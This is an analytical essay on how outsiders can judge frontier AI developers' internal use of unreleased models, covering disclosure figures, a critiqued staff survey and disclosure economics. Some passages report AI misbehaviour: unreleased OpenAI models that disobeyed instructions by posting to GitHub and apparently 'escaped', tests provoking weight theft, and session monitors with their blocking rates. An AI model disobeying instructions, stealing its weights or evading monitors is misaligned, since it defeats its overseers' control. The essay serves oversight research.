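# What Outsiders Can Learn About AI Developers' Internal Model Use

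## What outsiders want to know about internal model use

Internal use, or internal deployment, means a developer's use of an AI model in its own work, such as writing code, doing research, generating training data, or testing other models. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies use their newest models internally weeks or months before customers get them, and they never sell some of those models. Outsiders have only partial information about this use. They can read what a company publishes, study the models it eventually releases, listen to employees, and look into incidents. A few also see test results, legally required reports, or, under contract, the company's own systems.

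Researchers disagree about what counts as internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, restricted the term to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, counted a model if its developer uses it for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure. These tasks are AI research and engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the core systems.

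OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, a coding agent it sells, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. The first definition excludes Codex because customers have it too, while the second includes it. Charnock and colleagues argue that for most concerns it hardly matters whether customers can also buy the model, because what matters is how much autonomy it has inside the company and what controls surround it. That seems right, and the second, wider definition fits an outsider's questions better. But the public cannot try an unreleased model (one that its developer uses internally but the public cannot use yet or never will), so its capabilities are much harder to judge.

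### From training to release

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases: pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of data, and post-training, in which the developer shapes it into an assistant with particular habits and limits. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and staff may start working with the usable ones before training ends. One model name therefore covers several versions, and the version outsiders eventually read about may differ from the one staff used most of the time.

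OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems. During internal deployment, staff can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training, system-level protections and live monitoring.

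Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes this step in unusual detail. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so much stronger that the company added a 24-hour hold before staff could use it as an agent, a program that takes actions on a computer by itself. Specialists ran about a dozen quick checks, which included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to provoke the model into stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to staff on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it.

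Testing during the hold did not catch the worst behaviour. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and concedes that the most concerning ones surfaced only once staff were using the model under monitoring. The automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and the short deadline led testers to focus on blatant failures.

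Developers also differ on how much outside testing they complete before deploying a model internally. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, asked companies about this. One said that outside evaluations of scheming (covert pursuit of unintended goals), situational awareness and hacking ability had come before broad internal deployment. Another said that its outside safety tests finished afterwards.

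Internal use of a model can lead to several outcomes. Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview generally and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) recounts that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from its own staff after it misbehaved, then restored their access after building a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

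### How internal use differs from what customers get

Customers use a model that declines some requests, but the company may also have an internal helpful-only version of the same model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Researchers keep such versions because evaluators cannot measure how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic used one in some of its risk evaluations of Mythos Preview. Stix and colleagues point out that anyone on the staff with access to a helpful-only version has capabilities that the customer's version withholds. Some internal models have no public counterpart. Google's engineers have had a coding assistant trained on the company's proprietary data, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

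Computing power widens the gap between internal and external use. A model can work longer on a problem, or many copies can attempt it at once, and Charnock and colleagues note that this extra computation can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training would suggest. Customers work within budgets and usage limits, while the developer decides how much of its hardware to use internally. An employee and a customer may therefore get quite different results from the same model weights.

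Outsiders also want to know what permissions models have inside a company, which Stix and colleagues sort into reading, writing and executing. A model might read proprietary code, write the code that trains its successor, and run that code without waiting for a person. In 2025 the researchers had to present this as conjecture because no public evidence showed what developers allowed. OpenAI's later account of model access to Slack, repositories and infrastructure supports part of it. Some employees may be able to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, and a company may give all employees, selected teams or only a few leaders access to a model.

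Internal use is not looser in every respect. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Stix and colleagues expected companies to face pressure to apply weaker safeguards internally, since safeguards often reduce capability and a company has less reputation at stake with its own staff than with its customers. Outsiders cannot deduce from general principles which pressure is stronger at a given company.

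Internal use matters for safety because a model can cause harm before it is released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the main ways this could happen: outsiders may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research. Testing a model shortly before release is too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic told the news outlet Axios in November 2026 that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. However, METR grants that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft, and AI Frontiers sees the months before release as time in which defenders could repair weaknesses that a public model would expose.

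### Five questions and four tests

Most of what an outsider could ask falls under five questions.

1. Which models exist? The answer should cover unreleased models, helpful-only versions and copies that staff have adapted with further training, and say how each relates to a model on sale.
2. What can they do? Benchmark scores help, and so does a plain description of where internal models have pulled ahead of public ones.
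3. What does the developer use them for? This includes how long a model works without a person steering it, and what share of changes to the training systems a human expert reviews.
4. What safeguards apply? Outsiders would want to know who has access, which uses the company forbids, what it monitors, and whether anyone has tried to defeat the monitoring.
5. What has gone wrong? Near misses belong here as well as damage.

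Much of this detail comes from Charnock and colleagues, who group it under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They considered asking developers how many internal deployments were running at once, but dropped the question as a lower priority than tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That ranking is sensible for a regulator with limited time, but without an inventory, nobody outside can tell whether an answer to the other four questions covers every model or only those that reflect well on the developer.

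Any answer then has to pass four tests, and the first is who says it. Most answers are self-reports, meaning figures or descriptions from the developer or its staff that no outsider has checked. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can hold a published claim against them. That argument depends on the second test, which is who could check the claim. Regulators can use a false claim against a developer only if contrary facts come out, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks where no external party can look.

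The third test is how soon outsiders get the answer. OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had posted results on the public site GitHub against instructions, but Transformer calculated that the disclosure apparently came at least ten weeks after the event. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after every significant change in use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. With the 90-day limit alone, staff could start using a model and the developer could announce it publicly between two reports.

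The fourth test is how complete the answer is. The public version of Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview has some passages redacted. Anthropic says that publishing them would increase the risk of misuse, or reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it, and that an internal Stress-Testing Team has received the redacted text. Readers can at least see that something is missing. Unmarked omissions are harder to deal with because readers have no reason to ask about them.

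Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, posts this: "Our most capable models already help our engineers write code. We monitor their work closely and have seen no serious incidents." This is Larkfield's account of itself, and Larkfield holds the session logs that could confirm or refute it. The post gives no dates, so "have seen" might cover a year or a few days. Larkfield doesn't say how many models it uses or whether any are helpful-only, and it mentions using them for coding but not for work on training data. "Monitor closely" could mean that software blocks some actions or that an engineer occasionally reads a few transcripts, and Larkfield alone decides which incidents count as serious.

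Now suppose the developer had written: "On 1 May our staff were using six models, three of them unreleased and one helpful-only. Software reviewed every session involving tools. From February to April it halted 41 sessions, and an outside evaluator has read all 41 logs and will publish its own findings." This is far better because it lists the models in use on a specific date, gives the period in which the sessions were halted, and includes an outside check. But the evaluator has read only the logs of sessions that the software caught. To learn about any it missed, the evaluator would need a random sample of the other sessions.

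### Who receives what

The public can learn from what companies publish, what journalists find out, and the released models. Investors in a private company get the information they negotiate for, typically financial accounts and confidential briefings. Internal use is likely to appear in these as a cost, because the hardware it occupies earns no fees from customers, or as a legal risk.

Governments can receive information about internal use that the public does not see. Under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, the largest developers send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside" what those filings contain.

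Evaluators under contract may get the closest view of internal model use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to share with four of them, depending on the assessment: model checkpoints (snapshots), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the researchers responsible.

Visibility means being able to see something, transparency means being shown it, and verification means being able to check it. Visibility needs nobody's consent. For example, a break-in to another company's systems, such as the one at the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, can leave traces that the victim finds for itself. Transparency requires someone who holds the information to decide to share it, and they can share it selectively, as with a filing that goes only to California officials. Verification requires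 that someone else can test a claim against something other than the word of whoever made it.

An evaluator can have much of the second and still fall short on the third. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms that Apollo Research, one of the four firms, accepted. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An attestation has some value because it puts the company's name behind a statement, but only independent confirmation verifies the statement.

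Outsiders can also verify a result of internal model use while learning almost nothing else about that use. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Anthropic's Claude. It also reports that the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof. Software can check such a proof line by line, so people can accept the theorem without trusting Anthropic. But outsiders can't work out from the proof how many other research versions Anthropic has or what its staff do with them.

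## What developers say about their own use

Most information about internal use comes from developers' own reports, which no outsider has checked. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Outsiders can, however, check a mathematical proof without trusting the company whose model helped produce it.

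Self-reports vary in detail. An executive may mention a round number in an interview, while a blog post may have charts and a footnote on method. System cards include remarks on how staff used a model and what they thought of it. In risk reports, such as those Anthropic published in February and August 2026, a developer uses internal evidence to support a conclusion about the dangers of its models. Developers use staff surveys in blog posts, system cards and risk reports.

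### Shares of code

The best-known figures are shares of code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's own figure that AI generates 50% of the company's new code. That total isn't limited to AI development, and Google's engineers also work on search, maps and a phone operating system, so the figure is weak evidence of how Google builds AI models. A share like this can also mix very different kinds of help, from finishing a line that an engineer has started to writing a whole feature.

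Anthropic explains its counting more fully. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before its coding agent, Claude Code, launched in February 2025. The figure is the share of all lines merged to production that Anthropic's software can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code was auto-generated rather than typed by people.

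Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in effect that this was now true at Anthropic. Redwood Research disputed that earlier claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* By mid-2026 the 80% and 90% figures could both have been accurate, since only the 90% figure counts scripts that an engineer runs once and deletes.

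The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the essay compares against 2021–2025, a slightly different baseline because output per engineer had begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

The share of code that AI writes can be much larger than the share of work it does, because engineers do more than write code. Engineers who now write only a fifth of the lines may therefore be much less than five times as fast. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented developer, works 40 hours a week. She used to spend 10 hours writing code and 30 hours deciding what to build, reading colleagues' changes, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. Now a model writes 80% of her lines, and she spends 2 hours writing the rest.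 The same work takes her 32 hours, so she is 1.25 times as fast. If she also needs 3 hours to check the model's lines, the work takes 35 hours and she is only 1.14 times as fast. Even if the model wrote every line instantly and perfectly, she would still have 30 hours of other work, so she could be at most a third faster.

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* = 0.25 and *s* = 5, the whole becomes 1.25 times as fast. A fivefold overall speed-up would require *p* = 1, meaning that engineers did nothing except write code. Anthropic has run into the same limit, with human review becoming a bottleneck as engineers merged more code.

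AI can even write 80% of the code without saving anyone any time. If the Larkfield engineer writes 1,000 lines a week as before, and a model adds 4,000 lines of charts and tools that nobody would otherwise have built, AI has written 80% of the code but her original work is no faster. Counting lines can also understate what a model contributes, because a fix that saves days of work may add almost no code. Anthropic describes an incident in which tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, and Claude traced the problem to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, when an engineer would normally have taken two or three days.

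### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers its research work as a whole. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", performing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

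Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, and used its own models to rate the work. The total therefore covers only work that leaves a written trace, and could easily miss a conversation that settles the direction of a project. The growth could also be partly an effect of measurement, for example if staff started writing down more of what their agents did. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because over 90% of the work is rated at one of those two levels, and the difference between "large portions" under close direction and "most" under supervision is a matter of judgement. If the models' ratings became slightly higher, a lot of work could move from AL3 to AL4. That probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it is a good reason not to take 26% as precise.

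The figure also changed as journalists retold it. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Mint reported that the 90% includes the work Claude leads, which leaves roughly two-thirds for collaboration.

Anthropic released figures on monitoring at the same time. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it ran. Out of more than a billion decisions, the monitor blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. You can't tell from this rate whether the agents rarely attempted anything harmful or the monitor rarely noticed. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases.

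### OpenAI's "research intern"

TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met this goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

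The definition doesn't specify a success rate. A system that finished one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it along the way, could arguably qualify. OpenAI's other data better show what the system was like to work with. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents rarely did high-level planning.

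OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents succeed on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures are consistent with the September announcement, but they do not describe an intern who can go away for three days and come back with finished work.

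Some of OpenAI's figures measure how much staff use agents, not what the agents achieve. In October, the median researcher's daily use reached $2,400 at customer prices. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This is a clever question because people may find it easier to name a trade than to estimate a speed-up, but nobody had to make the trade.

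OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's index can't be compared directly, even though both companies have used frameworks from Epoch AI. OpenAI reports how often agents finish tasks of a given length, while Anthropic reports how much of the work reaches a given level of automation. Epoch AI has argued for a shared list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US database of occupations. The list would give developers common terms for reporting such figures.

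### A survey of 16 staff

Self-reports need closer scrutiny when a company uses them to argue that a model is safe. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. It used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model had scored at or near the maximum on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer settle the question, and Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

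The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this argument in May 2026. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 2% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%, so sixteen sincere answers of this kind can't show that a risk is very low.

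The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 respondents still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, it could correct only answers that were too high. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

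Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR considered the small sample a minor problem and the coarse answers a significant one. It also found a gap in the reasoning, because progress could speed up dramatically without full automation if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

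METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report. METR had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had released the model. For a model that stays inside the company, the conclusion would have had to depend more on the survey.

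Anthropic cooperated with the review. It supplied the survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups and examples of the model's mistakes, and it did not redact the review or use its power to veto publication. METR also wrote a second version of the review that anticipated two corrections from Anthropic. One would disclose the missing answer. The other would add the word "modest", which was part of the survey's description of the software improvements but was missing from the risk report. These corrections would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey more informative. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

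### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own experiment. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an essay updated in October 2026, calls the trial the most credible test of AI coding tools to date.

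The 19% slowdown is now out of date. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and they already knew their code so well that an assistant had less to add. The finding that still matters is that the programmers' own estimates of the effect were off by about 40 percentage points.

People might misjudge how much AI speeds them up for several reasons. They have to compare the time they took with the time they would have taken without AI, which they never observe. Work that takes less effort may also feel quicker than it is. And AI changes which tasks people take on. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. They may build it many times faster than they could by hand, but without AI they might never have built it, and it might not be worth much.

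For this reason, when METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked about value as well as speed. According to Angels Den, a site for start-up investors, the median respondent reported working at 3 times the speed but producing only 1.4 to 2 times the value, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. A METR researcher found a similar gap in the Claude Code transcripts of seven colleagues. The researcher estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks these colleagues gave to Claude, but believed that the true gain in productivity was substantially lower.

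METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 the experiment had become unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that it was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so its estimate was probably too low. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, which reproduces part of METR's explanation, mentions two further problems: METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people running several agents at once.

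So it would be a mistake to subtract 40 points from every survey published since 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which excludes work they took on only because they had AI, but they still had to imagine working without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research as one reason.

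### "The company published a number, so we know"

This argument assumes, among other things, that the company counted correctly. It often probably did, since many employees can see the underlying data and developers do publish caveats that make their figures less impressive. But Anthropic's summary of its survey of 16 people contained an error, and METR could identify it only because Anthropic had told METR more than it told the public.

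The argument also assumes that the company measured what the reader wants to know, which is usually the weakest premise. Lines of code don't measure hours of work, and the cost of running agents doesn't measure what they produce.

A figure may also cover the wrong set of cases. Anthropic's 80% excludes experimental code, although experiments are a large part of AI research, and the company does not say how much of the code came from unreleased models. In another test, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than its researchers had taken 64% of the time. But it had deliberately chosen 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. (Another copy of Claude did the judging.)

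Even a sound figure can go out of date quickly. The median daily use at OpenAI was a little over $600 in mid-August and had roughly quadrupled by October.

Still, if a company counts the same thing in the same way over time, the trend can be informative even when the level is doubtful. Anthropic's share of AI-written code rose from the low single digits to over 80% in about 15 months, and gaps in attribution can't plausibly account for that. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which studied internal models and non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies. This supports the general picture, but it doesn't confirm any particular percentage or show how much faster these companies are improving their models as a result. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for individual activities.

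## Why voluntary disclosures are a selected sample

An accurate figure can still mislead if the company that produced it also chose whether to publish it. This distortion, called a selection effect, arises because the facts a company discloses are not a representative sample. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, scores its unreleased model on ten unrelated tests, and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The ten scores will average about 50. If Larkfield publishes only the best one, readers will see a score of about 91 on average, and an auditor who checked it would find it correct.

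Readers can correct for selective disclosure if they know what a company's silence means. Economists have a well-known argument that selective silence doesn't work, because observers assume the worst about anyone who stays quiet.

### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out versions of this argument in 1981. Smith illustrates it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer will assume 2.9 for any of them. Every silent student above 2.9 does better by revealing their average. Once they have all done so, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to reveal theirs. The process repeats until only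 a student with the lowest possible average has nothing to gain from revealing it.

Applied to companies, the argument has five premises:

1. Disclosure is free. If it cost money, a firm with mediocre news might save the money and stay silent.
2. Disclosures are truthful, and observers know it. If firms could invent results, they would all claim excellent ones.
3. Observers know that the firm has the information. Otherwise a silent firm might simply have nothing to report.
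4. Everyone agrees on which news is good, and the firm wants to look as good as possible.
5. Observers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it.

If all five conditions hold, nearly every firm discloses without a law requiring it. Smith describes this result as "non-descriptive", since real firms withhold a lot of information. Much of the later theory tries to explain why they do.

### Costs, ignorance and claims nobody can check

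Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model drops the first premise and gives disclosure a cost *c*, such as the expense of verifying the information or the harm done when rivals learn it. A firm discloses only if its quality minus the cost exceeds the average quality of silent firms. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every firm below a threshold *T* stays silent, the silent firms average *T*/2. A firm at the threshold does equally well whether or not it discloses, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. Firms below 20 therefore stay silent if disclosure costs 10 points, and no firm discloses if it costs 50 or more.

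Disclosing internal model use can help an AI developer's competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that describing how an internal model relates to public ones could alert competitors to a new pretraining run well before release. News that a developer had moved much of its computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up their own shift. How much a disclosure helps competitors varies widely with the question. A developer gives away very little by stating how many unreleased models its staff use, but much more by explaining how those models produce training data. Trade secrecy therefore justifies some omissions better than others.

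Ronald Dye's 1985 model does not assume that observers know what information the firm has. Some managers have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them. Smith suggests that costs better explain silence where managers clearly hold the information, and that Dye's model better explains it where they may not. Both situations occur inside an AI developer. It can surely find out which models its staff can use, but it may never have measured how many harmful actions its monitor misses. If it publishes no figure, an outsider can't tell whether it never ran the test or got an embarrassing result.

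In both models, disclosures are truthful, perhaps because an auditor checks them or investors could sue. Claims about unreleased AI models often lack such safeguards. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its model o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The following April, Epoch AI found a score of about 10%, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. A different version of the model or a different computing budget could explain some of the gap. But Epoch could run the test only because it had access to the model. When OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, it had no plans to release anything that capable for several months.

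If readers can't check good news, they have less reason to believe it, and developers have less reason to publish it. Silence is then harder to interpret, because both careful and careless developers may stay quiet.

### How much a silent firm may be hiding

Dye's model shows how suspicious an observer should be. Suppose firms' quality, such as how well they control their internal models, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A fraction *p* of firms have no evidence of their quality and must stay silent. The rest can publish truthfully or stay silent. Readers can't tell the silent firms apart, so they credit each with the average quality of all silent firms.

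Firms with evidence publish if their quality is above a threshold *T*. A firm exactly at *T* gets the same credit either way, so *T* must equal the average quality of silent firms. Those firms consist of

- a fraction *p* of all firms, which have no evidence and average 50, and
- a fraction (1 − *p*) × *T*/100 of all firms, which have evidence of a quality below *T* and average *T*/2.

The threshold is the weighted average of the two:

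*T* = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)(*T*/100)(*T*/2)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(*T*/100)]

Multiplying out gives (1 − *p*)*T*² + 200*pT* − 10,000*p* = 0, and the positive solution is

*T* = 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*).

The fraction of silent firms that are hiding something then simplifies to 1 − √*p*.

If 100 of 200 firms have evidence, *T* is about 41, and about 41 of those 100 firms hide their evidence. The other 100 firms are silent because they have none, so about 29% of the roughly 141 silent firms are hiding evidence.

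| Firms with evidence | Those below this quality stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding something | Average quality among firms that publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% | 71 |
| 90% | 24 | 68% | 62 |
| 99% | 9 | 90% | 55 |

The true average is 50 in every row. When half of firms have evidence, a reader who looks only at published results will overestimate the industry average by about 21 points, even though every published result is true. But most silent firms in that row have nothing to publish, so accusing one of hiding results would usually be wrong. As firms become more likely to have measured something, fewer of them benefit from staying silent, and observers have more reason to suspect those that do stay silent.

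Smith cites research finding that firms volunteer bad news more often than models of this kind can explain. A firm may want a reputation for candour, or fear a lawsuit if it conceals a problem. AI developers also publish unflattering material, including incidents and failed safety tests, so the material a developer leaves out is not necessarily all worse than what it publishes.

### Good news for investors can alarm regulators

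The disclosure model assumes that everyone agrees on which news is good, and this is the assumption that fits AI developers worst. If an unreleased model can do weeks of research alone, investors may want to put in more money, while a regulator may ask what would stop the model if it went wrong. A developer trying to impress investors has a reason to publish its most striking results, which makes its models look more capable than they are. A developer worried about regulators has a reason to withhold the same results, so the public record understates what its models can do.

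Economists have studied similar conflicts between investors and competitors. As Smith explains, a firm has reason to announce a technical lead if the news discourages its rivals, but also to hide good news that would draw new competitors into its market. In a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, good news can also provoke someone to take action that harms the firm, and the firm may then disclose only moderate values. An AI developer in that position would publish results good enough to look competitive and keep the most startling ones private.

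Developers do sometimes volunteer alarming news about their models. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a significant leap in Mythos Preview's hacking abilities before any release. Anthropic may have been more willing to disclose this because it justified the decision to restrict the model and showed potential customers how strong the model was.

Developers can sometimes please both audiences by choosing the right subject, such as mathematics. A new proof shows that a model is extremely capable, and it frightens few people. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI and Anthropic used advanced mathematics as an unusual form of marketing in 2026, but this began to backfire as Americans grew more sceptical of AI.

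### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company grouped them into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes related arguments or alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI also released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and said that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

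The October release was a great improvement on OpenAI's earlier announcements because it gave outsiders the actual arguments and, for the first time in this series, an approximate number of attempts. In August, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it openly called "a selection of ten results". It claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In September, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but didn't name them.

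Outsiders used the arguments immediately. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because one proof contained a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had versions in Lean that a computer could check. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi noted that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

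Outsiders can't calculate the model's success rate from the number of problems attempted. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but one problem could lead to several results, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The model may have solved other problems that OpenAI considered too minor. Outsiders also can't learn from the total which kinds of problem the model failed to solve, which would help to show the limits of its abilities.

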